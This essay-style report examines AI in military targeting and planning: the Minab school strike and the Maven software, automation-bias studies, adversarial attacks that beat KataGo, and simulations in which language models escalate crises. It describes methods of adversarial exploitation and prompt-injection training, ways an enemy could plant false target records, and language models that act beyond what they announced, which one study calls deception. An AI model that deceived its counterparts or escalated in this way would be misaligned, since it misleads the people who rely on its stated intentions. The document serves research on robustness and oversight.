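The administration wanted an overwhelming first blow, which left less time to finalise targets, according to officials involved in the Pentagon's inquiry. They are quoted in the Los Angeles Times' *Inside the U.S. ‘kill chain’ that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026), which carries a Bloomberg investigation. The Pentagon had also cut Central Command's team for preventing civilian harm from ten people to one. Nobody from the team reviewed the Minab site, partly because of the cuts and partly because commanders had left the team out of the planning. Such a review was routine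 but not mandatory, and the officials could not say whether it would have caught the mistake. The Pentagon later refilled a handful of the posts, according to Straight Arrow News' *US commanders ignored warnings before approving strike that hit Iranian school*.

### The dead and the inquiry

Counts of the dead differ, and most originally came from Iranian officials. Doctors at the local hospital gave the lowest figure, which appears in an Associated Press reconstruction in The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). Iran's ambassador to the UN in Geneva gave reporters an early figure, which Stewart and Ali include in *Pentagon believes U.S. struck Iran girls elementary school, killing 150*. Sputnik, a Russian state outlet, cites a recent figure from Iran's Press TV in *Iran Launches Legal Action Against US Over Deadly Minab School Strike* (2026).

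| Toll | Origin of the figure | Reported by |
|---|---|---|
| At least 108 bodies | Hospital doctors on the day, who thought it an undercount | The Philadelphia Inquirer |
| 150 students | Iran's ambassador, within days | Stewart and Ali |
| 168 children and 14 teachers | Iranian state media, March | Cohen and colleagues |
| At least 175 people | Iranian officials, March | The New York Times |
| 156 people, including 120 children | Amnesty International | Straight Arrow News |
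| 168 people, including 123 children | Press TV, November | Sputnik |

The figure of 168 was first reported as the number of children killed and later as the total number of dead. The later usage better fits the most detailed breakdown, which Thomas Massie, a Republican congressman, gave in November and the Iranian agency Mehr News quotes in *اعتراف آمریکاییها به قتلعام کودکان میناب*. It lists 156 dead: 120 pupils, 26 teachers, seven parents who had come to fetch their children, a school driver, a pharmacy technician and a teacher's unborn child. In Fox News' *Hegseth announces Pentagon probe into deadly strike on Iranian school*, published in March, an Iranian-American journalist said that only sources close to the regime had confirmed any toll. Human Rights Watch (2026) matched some of the names on lists of the dead to body bags and caskets. The best-supported estimate seems to be around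 120 children and between 155 and 170 people in all.

Cohen reports in *US military hasn’t conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike* that the first two stages of the US military's damage assessment indicated within a week that it was probably responsible. In mid-March Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth announced a formal investigation led by a general from outside Central Command. The general submitted findings in April, and Central Command has held them since. By early July, Central Command had not ordered the usual third stage of the damage assessment, a full review of the intelligence by DIA analysts. One US official told CNN that the investigation replaced that stage, and that the delay came from having to trace failures that went back years.

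In July, Senator Tim Kaine wrote to Hegseth to ask what procedures analysts have for reporting doubts about a target and why this one stayed on the list, requesting answers by 14 August (Kaine, 2026). In September, officials said the report had been nearly complete for months, and a UN fact-finding mission found reasonable grounds to believe that the strike was a war crime, according to Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery*. In November, Iran announced lawsuits in the United States and four European countries, and Massie introduced articles of impeachment against Hegseth that cite the strike. The Pentagon says the investigation is still ongoing and has not published its findings, so nearly everything known about the causes comes from unnamed officials.

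### The dispute over AI's part

Officials who had seen the preliminary findings told The New York Times that new technology was an unlikely cause and ordinary human error a more likely one. Albergotti argues that AI would probably not have made this error, because software can compare satellite images of thousands of sites, and even an internet search would have found the school. He notes that the military mostly used AI to find unknown or moving targets, whereas this compound had probably been on a list for years.

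The officials who later described the inquiry to Bloomberg placed more emphasis on the software. Staff loaded the site into the Maven Smart System with its old classification, and it became one of the recommended targets for the first day. Maven had cut much of the work of preparing target lists from hours to minutes. Some staff at Central Command expected it to flag stale or inconsistent intelligence, though nobody has explained why. Palantir replied that it is not responsible for the underlying data or for finding flaws in it, and that there is no evidence its software was at fault. Just Security's *When Intelligence Fails* suggests that the software may have "laundered" the old mistake by making a ten-year-old label seem as authoritative as a fresh analysis.

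The wrong label dates from the years when the building was part of the base, before the Pentagon started Project Maven, so AI did not create it. The information needed to correct it existed both inside the US government and on the open internet.

It is much less clear how much difference speed made. The building had passed several unhurried peacetime reviews, so it might have passed a slower wartime review too. But commanders seem to have overridden the warnings because of the rush, and those warnings were the last good chance to stop the strike. Albergotti is probably right that image comparison could have found the change. But the software was available and may not have been used, which is more a criticism of how the headquarters worked than an argument for AI.

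The accounts of the warnings are also hard to reconcile. If staff relied on Maven to flag old data, they presumably did not see a flag, yet CNN's sources describe flags that senior officers saw and overrode. Perhaps the alerts appeared in one program and staff working in another never saw them. Investigators could settle this by establishing what each person saw on screen. The remedy depends on the answer, because a clearer warning would help staff who saw none but would not stop a commander who had already decided to go ahead.

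The same kind of mistake has happened without AI. In 1999 the CIA used outdated maps to locate the headquarters of a Yugoslav arms agency in Belgrade, but the building it identified was the Chinese embassy. The air strike killed three people. Military planners had assumed that the CIA had verified the site. Before the Minab strike, some staff seem to have made a similar assumption about software.

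### What experiments show about human review

In *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?* (1999), Skitka, Mosier and Burdick tested how well people catch a machine's mistakes by putting 80 students in a simple flight simulator. Some had a computer aid that was usually right, and the rest relied on the gauges alone. When the aid failed to point out an event, the students who had it responded correctly 59 per cent of the time, compared with 97 per cent for those without it. When the aid made a wrong recommendation, students followed it in about 65 per cent of cases, even though reliable gauges in front of them showed it was wrong.

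Professional training does not remove the effect. Mosier, Skitka and colleagues tested 25 airline pilots in a simulator for *Automation Bias* (1998). Every pilot who dealt with a false engine-fire message shut the engine down, though the other instruments looked normal. Many later remembered other signs of a fire that had never appeared. A reviewer who sincerely reports checking a target could also be misremembering.

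*Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook et al., 2024) used a task closer to a military one. More than 500 civilians saw a quick series of images, decided whether a person was an enemy or a civilian, and then heard a robot's opinion, which was random. When the robot disagreed, people reversed their decision in 58 per cent of cases in one experiment and 67 per cent in the other. Their accuracy fell from about 70 per cent to about 50 per cent. The images were brief and hard to judge, which gave people good reason to doubt themselves. An analyst with time to study a clear photograph may reverse fewer decisions.

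The largest earlier study is *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024), in which Horowitz and Kahn surveyed 9,000 adults in nine countries. Respondents identified aircraft and could change their answer after advice from a human analyst or an AI system. People with the least experience of AI were slightly inclined to distrust it. Those with a little more knowledge were the most likely to rely on it too much, and the effect levelled off among the most knowledgeable. Many more people have used AI since then, so the share in each group has surely changed. If the pattern still holds, a short introductory course could make staff officers more likely to rely on AI too much.

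In *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making* (2023), however, Alon-Barkat and Busuioc found that people followed an algorithm's advice no more than they followed the same advice from a human expert. They ran three experiments in the Netherlands, with 605, 904 and 1,345 participants, the last group being civil servants. Their result is compatible with the flight simulator result, which came from a comparison with having no aid. It suggests that people defer to advice that looks authoritative, whether it comes from a person or a machine. This is consistent with Minab, where people had produced the label that reviewers accepted for years.

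Controlled experiments on serving military personnel are much scarcer, and the evidence about them comes mostly from accidents and exercises. During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, US Patriot air-defence batteries shot down a British and an American aircraft, killing three airmen. John Hawley, an army psychologist who studied the system afterwards, blamed the incidents partly on crews' uncritical trust in its automation. In a milder case, an Army War College team accepted an infeasible plan in 2025 because "the machine" had approved it. None of this evidence shows how often trained targeting staff catch wrong records.

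### Lavender and the 20-second review

The best-known claim about review times concerns Lavender, an Israeli system for identifying suspected members of Hamas and Islamic Jihad in Gaza. Yuval Abraham interviewed six Israeli intelligence officers for his article *Lavender* (2024), published by +972 Magazine and Local Call. They said the system had marked as many as 37,000 people early in the war, and that the army approved its use after a sample check found it about 90 per cent accurate. One officer described spending about 20 seconds on each target before authorising a strike, mainly to confirm that the person was a man.

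The Israeli military denied that it uses an AI system to identify militants or to predict whether someone is one. It described the system as a database for cross-referencing intelligence sources, not a list of people it may attack. It said its analysts must examine each target independently under its rules and international law. The two accounts partly overlap, since a database that cross-references sources can still determine whose name an analyst looks at. They conflict over how much the analyst then does. Records of the time analysts spent on each name and the share they rejected could resolve this, but the military has not published them.

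If the officers' figures are right, reviewing the whole list would have taken about 206 hours, or five weeks' work for one person. One name in ten, or 3,700 in total, would be wrong, and checking for a man's voice or name would catch only the women among them. A civilian man with the same name as a militant would always pass. The review was weak because of what the reviewer checked, as well as because each check took only 20 seconds.

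The same problem occurred at Minab, even though reviewers had years to catch the error. Several approvals may amount to only one check if later reviewers rely on the first. Suppose each reviewer misses a wrong label 30 per cent of the time. Four reviewers working independently would all miss it less than 1 per cent of the time (0.3⁴ = 0.008), but if the last three simply accept the first one's approval, the figure stays at 30 per cent.

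### How an enemy could use stale records

An enemy can also try to cause this kind of error deliberately, and two ways of doing so are easier than breaking into a database. It can let the attacker catalogue a headquarters and then quietly move out. The record will stay wrong until somebody checks it, and an attacker who relies on it will waste missiles or, if civilians have moved in, kill them and take the blame. The enemy can also put a command post in a building that the attacker has recorded as a clinic.

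The attacker's strikes may show the defender which records are old. If missiles hit five buildings that a unit left in 2022, and none that it has occupied since, the defender can work out roughly when the attacker last updated its list. Anything that moved after that date is probably safer than it looks. The defender can also exploit the order in which analysts check targets. If they always refresh mobile targets first, a defender who keeps launchers moving will keep them from rechecking the fixed sites.

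False records are harder to plant but more useful to the enemy, because they can look new. A forged document, a staged radio message or a double agent could put a wrong label with a current date into the database. Checks for old data alone would miss it, and the experiments suggest that reviewers would often miss it too, particularly when it matches what they expect.

### Expiry dates, provenance and better checks

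The simplest remedy is to give each record an expiry date, after which it cannot go on a strike list until someone has confirmed it. The old platform apparently had a similar rule, and commanders overrode it. An expiry date is stronger than a warning only if it is hard to override. For instance, the system could require the commander to name each target and give a written reason for it, and it should not allow a thousand records to be overridden at once.

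The extra work looks manageable if the rule applies only when planners nominate a target. If confirming a site took two hours, 50 analysts could confirm a thousand sites in a 40-hour week. The DIA and the agency that handles satellite imagery have dozens or even hundreds of analysts at the combatant commands, according to The New York Times. Continually rechecking every record in the database would take far more work.

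Expiry should also be counted from the date of the latest evidence rather than the latest review. The Minab entry went through several reviews, so a clock that restarted at each one might have shown it as fresh. The evidence date is part of a record's provenance, the history of where each item came from, when someone observed it and who changed it. Provenance also shows when reports that seem to agree all copy a single source. After a strike, investigators could use it to find other targets that relied on the same bad entry.

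Linking the databases would have brought the 2019 remark to the people choosing targets. But if every connected tool could change the target database, an intruder could alter it by breaking into the weakest one. A safer design would let a remark from any tool suspend a target until a person has reviewed it, but require stronger evidence to add a target. An enemy could still abuse this by planting doubts about real bases, but the resulting extra checks and delayed strikes would do less harm than a strike on a school.

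The same caution applies to public sources. Some targeting experts want software to compare target lists with services such as Google Maps and flag any conflict. Such a check would very likely have flagged the school. But if a listing were enough to remove a target, a defender could protect a missile depot by listing a kindergarten there, so a conflict should prompt a new review of the site.

Palantir has since added a function to Maven that re-examines the intelligence behind a target, and a person familiar with it told Bloomberg that it has already caught some anomalies. Such a tool could save analysts a lot of work. For example, if 20 of 1,000 fixed sites have changed their use, and the software correctly flags 18 of them but wrongly flags 147 others, analysts have 165 sites to examine instead of 1,000. But they may stop looking at the remaining 835, which include the two changed sites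 that the software missed. A headquarters could guard against this with the same random checks that would suit Agent Network, as long as the analysts do not see the existing labels.

A targeting staff could also measure how well its reviewers catch errors. Airport security services project images of fake weapons onto scans of real luggage to see whether screeners notice. The staff could run a similar test in exercises by inserting records it knows are wrong, such as a school labelled as a barracks, and counting how many the reviewers approve. If reviewers working at wartime speed caught only 6 out of 20, the commander would learn before a war that their approval was weak evidence that a record was correct.

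## How opponents trained against KataGo beat it

Iran did nothing to cause the mistake at Minab. The clearest evidence of how a deliberate opponent can defeat a strong program comes from Go, a board game in which two players take turns placing stones to surround territory and capture each other's groups. Both players see the whole board, the rules stay fixed, and researchers can run thousands of games. KataGo, a free program that David Wu released in 2019, plays well above the level of the best humans. Since 2022, researchers have repeatedly trained programs that beat it, including some that lose to human amateurs.

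### Self-play and its blind spots

KataGo combines a neural network with a search. For any position, the network suggests plausible moves and estimates who is likely to win. The search plays out the promising moves and uses the resulting positions to correct the network's initial assessment. In Go Magic's *David Wu on Building KataGo, the Limits of Go AI*, Wu explains that the program plays many games against itself using the network and the search together. The network then trains to predict this combined play, which is stronger than its own. A better network makes the search better, which produces better games to learn from.

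Self-play can leave weaknesses in place, because if neither copy of the program ever tries a certain trick, neither learns to answer it. A player with an obvious flaw will lose games to its own copy, and idealised versions of self-play converge on a Nash equilibrium, which no opponent can exploit. Real training, however, covers only a tiny part of the game, mostly positions that KataGo's own play would lead to. Beating every known opponent is also weak evidence that a program can't be exploited, since exploitability depends on the best possible opponent, which the program may never have played.

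Self-play can also cycle through the same strategies. In rock, paper, scissors, a learner that always switches to whatever beats its last strategy moves from rock to paper to scissors and back to rock. *GARIP* (2026) tested a remedy that ties the learner to a running average of its own past play. It helped in five of six games. The exception was a small version of Japanese chess, in which ordinary self-play stabilized without it and was the hardest to exploit. Self-play is therefore more fragile in some games than in others. Some researchers had expected such cycles to matter little among very strong Go players.

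### How the attackers learned

In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained a new program specifically to beat KataGo, using a modified training loop they call victim-play. The attacker started with random moves and played against a frozen copy of KataGo, learning only from its own turns. When it searched ahead, it used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies. The researchers began with early, weaker versions of KataGo and moved to stronger ones as the attacker improved. They could run the network on any position but did not use its internal weights, so they had roughly the same access as someone who had bought a copy of the program.

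The researchers' first attacker took about 20 GPU-days to train (a GPU-day is one graphics processor running for a day), or 0.13 per cent of the computing used to train KataGo. It won 99.9 per cent of games against KataGo playing without search, a version about as strong as a top-100 European player. The attacker got KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while the attacker was ahead under the computer scoring rules. After the researchers added a rule to stop KataGo passing prematurely, the attacker lost all 1,000 test games.

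The researchers repeated the training against the patched version. The second attacker took 2,223 GPU-days to train, 14 per cent of the compute used to train KataGo, and exploits a different weakness. It induces KataGo to build a large ring of stones, then surrounds the ring and captures it. For most of the game KataGo typically estimates its chance of winning at above 99 per cent, and the estimate often collapses only one move before the capture. The table gives the attacker's results against KataGo without the passing rule.

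| Positions KataGo examined per move | Games | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| None (network only) | 1,000 | 100% |
| 4,096 | 1,000 | 97.3% |
| 1 million | 50 | 82% |
| 10 million | 50 | 72% |

When KataGo examines 4,096 positions per move, it is much stronger than the best human players. Examining ten million takes more than an hour per move on an expensive home computer. The last two rows are based on few games, so the true figure in the bottom row could be anywhere from about 58 to 84 per cent. Still, extra search clearly helped KataGo, but did not make it safe from the attack. The attacker gained nothing from examining more than about 600 positions per move, which suggests that its advantage came from exploiting KataGo's weakness rather than from looking further ahead.

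These results also give a lower bound on exploitability. If the players take each colour equally often, the most any player can guarantee is winning half the games. A program that loses 97 per cent of its games to one opponent therefore has an exploitability of at least 47 percentage points. The true figure could be higher, because a better attacker might exist.

The attacker had very little general skill. Amateurs beat it by playing normally, yet it beat KataGo, which beats amateurs. A ranking by strength cannot represent these results, and testing KataGo against ever stronger conventional players would never have revealed the flaw. As far as Wang and colleagues know, nobody had exploited it in the roughly three years that enthusiasts and professionals had been using KataGo.

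People could copy the method. A Go expert on the team studied the attacker's games and then, without computer help, won more than 90 per cent of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public server. The expert also won after giving the bot nine extra stones at the start. By comparison, Go Magic's *Shin Jinseo vs KataGo* (2026) reports that the world's strongest professional received two extra stones and more time in a match against KataGo this year, to make the chances roughly equal.

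Several other strong programs, including closed ones, shared KataGo's weakness, and other players used the ring trick against them. The attacking program did much worse against programs it had not trained against, winning 6.1 per cent of games against Leela Zero and 3.5 per cent against ELF OpenGo. A person who understood the trick could adapt it to a new opponent, but the program needed more training to do so.

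### Three defences and the renewed attacks

In December 2022 KataGo's developers began starting 0.08 per cent of its self-play games from positions that already contained a ring. By May 2023 the original attacker won none of 50 games against a version that examined just 32 positions per move. Wang and colleagues then trained the attacker for another 1,155 GPU-days against defended versions, and its win rate recovered to 47 per cent when KataGo examined 4,096 positions per move. The wins still came from rings, built in a slightly different way.

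Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested this defence for longer and tried two more. For the second, they ran nine rounds of training an attacker to beat KataGo and then training KataGo against it. For the third, they built a new Go program around a vision transformer, a type of network that can relate distant parts of the board directly. Wu had suspected that the older design, which combines information from small neighbourhoods, caused the trouble with large rings. The researchers then tested each defence against an attacker trained to beat it.

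| Defence | Renewed attack | Positions the defender examined per move | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-made positions, December 2023 | Ring | 4,096 | 65% |
| Hand-made positions, December 2023 | "Gift" of two stones | 512 | 91% |
| Hand-made positions, May 2024 | Larger ring | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds | Ring, last attacker in the series | 65,536 | 42% |
| Nine rounds | Ring, attacker trained separately | 512 | 81% |
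| Nine rounds | The same attacker | 4,096 | 4% |
| Vision transformer | Ring | 65,536 | 78% |

The new "gift" attack leads KataGo to give away two stones for no benefit, in a position where a rule against repetition stops it from recapturing. Developing the attack took 6 per cent of the compute used to train the defender. The larger ring appeared after the developer had added examples of the earlier ring and the gift to the training data.

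The nine rounds made KataGo much safer against attackers it had seen, and it lost only a few per cent of games to them. They also made new attacks harder, as the drop from 81 to 4 per cent shows. But the last attacker in the series still won often against a deep search, and it had used only 26 per cent as much compute as the defender. The successive rings differed in size, position on the board and the stones inside them. People barely notice these differences, but KataGo had to learn each variant more or less from scratch.

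The transformer program lost 2.5 per cent of its games to the original attacker, which had never trained against it. This makes it unlikely that the older network design alone caused the weakness. Tseng and colleagues suspect self-play, because a program is unlikely to explore strange positions when its opponent plays the same way it does. That is plausible but unproven, since they did not train an equally strong program by another method.

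Defending against a fixed attack took little computing in all this work. In the nine rounds, finding attacks took 18 times as much computing as training against them. A defender who learns of an attack early can therefore fix the weakness quickly, at least until the next variant appears. Finding the attacks before an opponent does is harder.

### Results from 2025 and 2026

Ju, Wu and colleagues, in *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* (2025), combined the older kind of network layer with transformer layers. Their network was better at recognising rings, and in 24 games from the original attacker, the estimated chance of a successful attack fell from 70 to 24 per cent. KataGo's first defence also did well against the original attacker but failed against a retrained one, and the same may happen to this network.

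Wu says that KataGo now judges the vast majority of the troublesome positions correctly, thanks to many more hand-made examples, but he considers the underlying problem unsolved. In ordinary positions, a rule of thumb about the points around an enclosed space usually shows whether a group can survive. The network extrapolates from these positions to rings, where the rule fails. It needs many examples to learn this exception, which a person can grasp from a few, and its training data can always lack some unusual combination of ring, liberties and neighbouring groups.

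KataGo moved to transformer networks in 2026. AI Sensei, a company that sells game analysis, reports that the new networks give significantly stronger analysis at about the same speed. No one seems to have published an attempt to train an attacker against them. The earlier transformer program's losses are a reason to try this before assuming that the change has removed the weakness.

Another approach is to train a program against a varied population of opponents instead of a single copy of itself. *Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compared several such methods with a program trained alone. The programs trained against populations were generally harder to exploit, but every frozen program eventually lost more than half its games to an attacker trained against it.

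Repeated training has worked better for language models. *GPT-Red* (2026) trained attacking and defending models together on prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in text that a model reads. The defenders became steadily more robust on tests kept out of training, and did better than models trained against fixed attackers. The larger variety of attacks may explain this result. Such tests are harder to pass than a replay of old attacks, but easier than a new attacker trained against the finished model.

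Finding weaknesses may also become easier. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) describes MADRID, a method that searches directly for situations in which a program plays badly, without first training another program to attack it. An armed force could use such a search on its own planning software, but an enemy with a copy of the software could do the same.

### What carries over to war

Secrecy is probably a military defender's best protection. The attackers could run KataGo as often as they liked, while an enemy usually has no copy of a headquarters' planning software. But an enemy may steal a copy or buy the commercial model inside it. A rough understanding of a weakness can also be enough, as it was for the expert who copied the ring trick. Secrecy also prevents volunteers from finding flaws for the defender. Outsiders found KataGo's flaw only because anyone could download the program,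 whereas the owner of a secret planning system has to pay people to attack it.

War also offers fewer repetitions. An army may cross a major river only once in a campaign, so the enemy has little chance to learn how its software plans crossings. Supply runs and tanker flights happen every day, so both the enemy and the army's own staff can learn from them. In the earlier convoy example, the enemy's adaptation cut the success rate from 90 to 45 per cent. If the staff review the planner whenever at least two of the last four runs fail, the first four runs after the change have about a 76 per cent chance of triggering a review. At the original success rate, any four runs have about a 5 per cent chance of triggering a false alarm. The staff get no such warning before a one-off river crossing, and KataGo's confident estimates suggest that the software's forecast may not warn them either.

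Hidden information gives a military planner only limited protection. It stops an enemy from reading the plan directly and lets the planner gain from choosing at random. But it also means that a headquarters must rely on reports the enemy can falsify, whereas KataGo lost even with a perfect view of the board. Programs trained by self-play on games with hidden cards can also be fragile. In *When Actions Disappear* (2026), an attacker could remove some of a poker program's options, much as an enemy might destroy a bridge or jam a radio link. As the game grew from 50 to 5,531 states, the attacker's advantage over random removal rose from 2.2 to 4.8 times. Further training did not let the programs recover. These are toy games, so the trend might not hold at the scale of a military campaign.

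A rule change such as a new weapon may make an enemy's favourite trick obsolete, but it also puts the planning software in conditions it has not trained for. The change will often favour the side that introduces the weapon, because that side chooses the timing.

US military researchers have met this problem many times. *First-Year Report of ARL Director’s Strategic Initiative (FY20‒23)* (Narayanan, Vindiola and colleagues, 2021) reviews planning aids from the 1990s onwards, including RAID, a DARPA project to anticipate enemy plans in which game-solving algorithms worked best. These tools gave good results once their makers had described the problem precisely, but each new weapon or tactic then required long and expensive work by hand. The researchers hoped that a program could avoid this by learning directly from simulated battles, and trained an "artificial commander" in StarCraft II that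 scored about as well as a human. KataGo learned Go mostly from its own games, but people still had to supply the rings by hand, which shows that this kind of learning does not remove all the manual work.

Military officers can reject a plan that software proposes, a safeguard KataGo lacked because it played these matches alone. Amateurs easily handle the positions that defeat KataGo, so an officer with ordinary tactical sense might notice a trap that the software has missed. The officer would have to look at the map before seeing the software's forecast, because a 99 per cent estimate of success would discourage most people from looking again.

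The KataGo results do not make a 97 per cent failure rate likely for a command system, but they do suggest a better way to test one. Testers could freeze the planner, train an opponent against it, and report to the people who approve it how often the opponent won and how much computing and access it needed. A planner that an opponent learns to beat in a week on a few processors is a much greater risk than one that holds out against a year of training on thousands, even if both beat every standard opponent.

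### SCEPTER's search for plans

DARPA has tried to apply the methods of game programs to military planning through SCEPTER, the Strategic Chaos Engine for Planning, Tactics, Experimentation and Resiliency. SCEPTER is meant to search through many possible plans by machine and check the promising ones in detailed simulations. Aaron Kofford, the programme manager, compared it to the chess engines that help people analyse their games. Early in the programme, he told Breaking Defense that it was "a pretty crazy idea" and that the team was still finding out whether it could work.

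The main obstacle is the number of possible moves. A Go player can choose from at most 361 points, while a commander's options have no clear limit. DARPA hired three organisations to narrow those options in different ways. Charles River Analytics combined experts' rules of thumb with machine learning. Parallax Advanced Research had experts draw flowcharts of events and plausible responses, and a retired Air Force sergeant drafted one with almost a thousand events. BAE Systems trained simplified models on the output of existing military simulations, because the originals run too slowly for millions of practice battles.

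All three methods leave things out, and an enemy may exploit exactly what they omit. Suppose a simplified model ignores mud. A search through millions of plans will tend to find ones that send tanks across wet fields, because the model makes them look fast. The detailed simulation should reveal this mistake if it represents mud properly, but it can't reveal an error it shares with the simplified model, such as the omission of an enemy tactic that nobody has programmed. KataGo's early passing was a fault of this kind, because its opponent won through the way the game ended rather than through the fighting that KataGo had learned to do well.

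DARPA planned to have military planners judge whether SCEPTER's results were useful. Planners can probably reject an absurd plan, but professionals thought KataGo's moves were excellent, and opponents trained against it still beat it. SCEPTER's simulations would allow a harder test, in which a second program plays the enemy and trains against the first program's plans.

### The Mindgame tournament

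The US Marine Corps has set up a tournament, Mindgame, that could provide some evidence about how people play against an AI. Service members, government civilians and defence contractors play online against an opponent built by a company called Strategy Robot. The games run on Command Professional Edition, a commercial military simulation, and involve drone swarms and carrier strike groups. According to an announcement quoted in *Military service members to square off against AI in ‘Mindgame’ tournament* (Harper, 2026), the opponent uses game theory and adjusts its strategy during play instead of following a script. Players can ask a language model about their past games to find their mistakes.

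The schedule runs from 1 December 2026 to 1 April 2027, so there are no results yet. Four months is long enough for players to look for habits in the AI's play and share what they find. If they won 20 per cent of games in December and 60 per cent in March against an unchanged version, they would probably have found a weakness, though they might just have become better at the simulation. The organisers could check by having the same players also face a different opponent. If the company updates the AI halfway through, the comparison will be much harder to interpret.

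The announcement offers prizes to the top performers, however they win. A separate prize for a trick that other players can repeat would encourage people to search for flaws like the ring. If nobody finds one, that will be only weak evidence that the AI has none, because three years of human play did not expose KataGo's flaw. A program trained against a frozen copy of the Mindgame AI would search much more thoroughly.

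## Language models as advisers in simulated crises

Researchers study how language models behave in a crisis by building simulations with their own rules. A model plays or advises a national leader over several turns. Each turn, it reads a description of the situation and usually picks from a list of actions that ranges from negotiation to heavy strikes or nuclear war. Unlike a game of Go, a crisis doesn't give an adviser a clear win or loss, so researchers score the model's choices for escalation (a rise in the level of threat or violence), consistency or compliance with the laws of war. Most of these simulations involve national leaders rather than theatre commanders, but they still bear on operational planning because the options a model gives a staff also reflect its habits in judging threats and enemies.

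### The first experiments

*Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) introduced a design that others have since reused. Eight fictional nations, all run by the same model, chose from 27 actions on each of 14 simulated days, and a second model summarised the consequences. Actions scored −2 for de-escalation, 0 for keeping the status quo, 4 for posturing, 12 for non-violent escalation, 28 for violence and 60 for a nuclear attack. The table shows results from ten runs per model in a scenario that began without conflict.

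| Model | Average escalation score | Violent actions | Nuclear actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 20.9 | 2.0% | 0.2% |
| GPT-4 | 9.8 | None | None |
| Claude 2.0 | 4.8 | Under 0.1% | None |
| Llama 2 Chat | 4.4 | 2.6% | 0.2% |
| GPT-4 Base | 19.1 | 5.7% | 7.1% |

GPT-4 Base once justified a nuclear strike with the words "We have it! Let's use it." It lacked the extra training that companies use to make models follow instructions and avoid harm, so its behavior is weak evidence of how the models people use would behave.

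The average escalation score is a poor guide to danger. GPT-4 scored twice as high as Llama 2 Chat but never used violence, while Llama 2 Chat occasionally used nuclear weapons. Some runs also escalated suddenly, with the score rising by more than half in a single day, and Rivera and colleagues found no pattern that would have predicted it. These models are several generations old, so the rates themselves are now mainly of historical interest.

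### Comparison with human experts

*Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth, Corso and colleagues, 2024) compared language models with people in a crisis game. The 214 participants, from military, government, intelligence and academic backgrounds, formed 48 teams that played advisers to the US president. In the first move, a US carrier group faced many Chinese militia boats near Taiwan, and the teams set rules for using a new AI-enabled weapon. In the second, the weapon had misfired and caused Chinese casualties. GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o simulated whole teams playing the same game.

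The researchers found no statistically significant difference between GPT-3.5 and the human teams in how often they chose 16 of the game's 21 possible actions. The same was true of ten actions for GPT-4 and nine for GPT-4o, so the newer models were not closer to the experts. With 48 human teams, the researchers could easily have missed small differences.

The simulated team members rarely disagreed. Describing them all as "strict pacifists" or as "aggressive sociopaths" did not significantly change their choices. This would be a serious fault in a model that plays the enemy in a staff's wargame, because a cautious enemy and a reckless one would make much the same moves.

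The models responded to orders, but not always as a commander might expect. When the researchers added the president's three priorities to the briefing (protect American lives, limit damage to the ships and avoid escalation, in that order), GPT-3.5 fired on the Chinese boats more often. This is defensible given the ranking, but a commander who included the third priority to prevent shooting would have got more of it.

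### Nuclear crises with deadlines

Kenneth Payne of King's College London ran the most detailed experiment on more recent models, reported in *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026). GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played rival nuclear powers in 21 games totalling 329 turns. Each model played six games against each of the others and one against itself.

In each turn, a model assessed the situation, forecast the opponent's next action, announced an intention and then chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. The 30 possible actions ran from complete surrender (−95) to all-out nuclear war (1,000). The models received descriptions of the actions but not the numbers. Both sides moved at once. The side with the more escalatory action gained territory, and a lead of five points won the game. Actions at the nuclear level carried a 5 to 15 per cent risk of an accident that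 pushed them further up the scale.

Payne reports tactical nuclear use in 95 per cent of the games. That figure may be too high, because it counts every action at 450 or above, and the actions at 850 and 950 are threats. All-out nuclear war occurred three times. Gemini chose it once, and in the other two cases accidents escalated lesser choices by GPT-5.2. No model picked any of the eight concessions on the list, even when losing.

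The scoring partly explains this. A player who backed down lost territory to any opponent who did not, and the models could see the territory change after every turn. Refusing to concede was often the right strategy in this game, so it is weak evidence that the models would refuse in a crisis where concessions can bring peace.

Twelve of the games had a deadline of 12 to 20 turns, after which the side with more territory won. The other nine could run for up to 40 turns. The win counts in the table exclude games that models played against themselves.

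| | Claude Sonnet 4 | GPT-5.2 | Gemini 3 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wins without a deadline | 6 of 6 | 0 of 4 | 1 of 4 |
| Wins with a deadline | 2 of 6 | 6 of 8 | 3 of 8 |
| Average action without a deadline | 187 | 78 | 183 |
| Average action with a deadline | 198 | 200 | 180 |
| Actions close to the announced one | 72% | 75% | 50% |
| Average forecast error, in points | 85 | 97 | 149 |

GPT-5.2 changed the most. Payne describes it as passive without a deadline, though its average action was close to the level of a full-scale conventional assault (80). With a deadline, it reached the nuclear-use threshold in every game. All six of its wins came in deadline games, which would happen only about 3 per cent of the time if the wins had fallen at random among its 12 games. The deadline may not be the only cause, because those scenarios also had more alarming stories. One included a warning that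 the player's government faced destruction and that "all options must be considered". Payne acknowledges that the design cannot fully separate the two effects. Running the same story with and without a deadline would separate them.

### Deception and forecasting

Claude usually did what it had announced when the stakes were low. When they were higher, it went further than it had announced 60 to 70 per cent of the time. Opponents could see this record but still failed to adjust. Payne calls the pattern deception, and some of the model's written reasoning supports that. But he describes a procedure in which each side saw the other's announcement only after both had acted, so a false announcement could shape expectations about later turns but could not mislead anyone about the current one.

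Payne's most dramatic example fits the word less well. In one game, GPT-5.2 held back for 18 turns and then chose a campaign of several nuclear strikes, which an accident turned into all-out war. Gemini had forecast a conventional attack. Payne writes that GPT-5.2 exploited its reputation for restraint, but GPT-5.2 had announced exactly the action it chose. Its stated reason was that it was losing with one turn left, which is enough to explain the change without a trick prepared long in advance.

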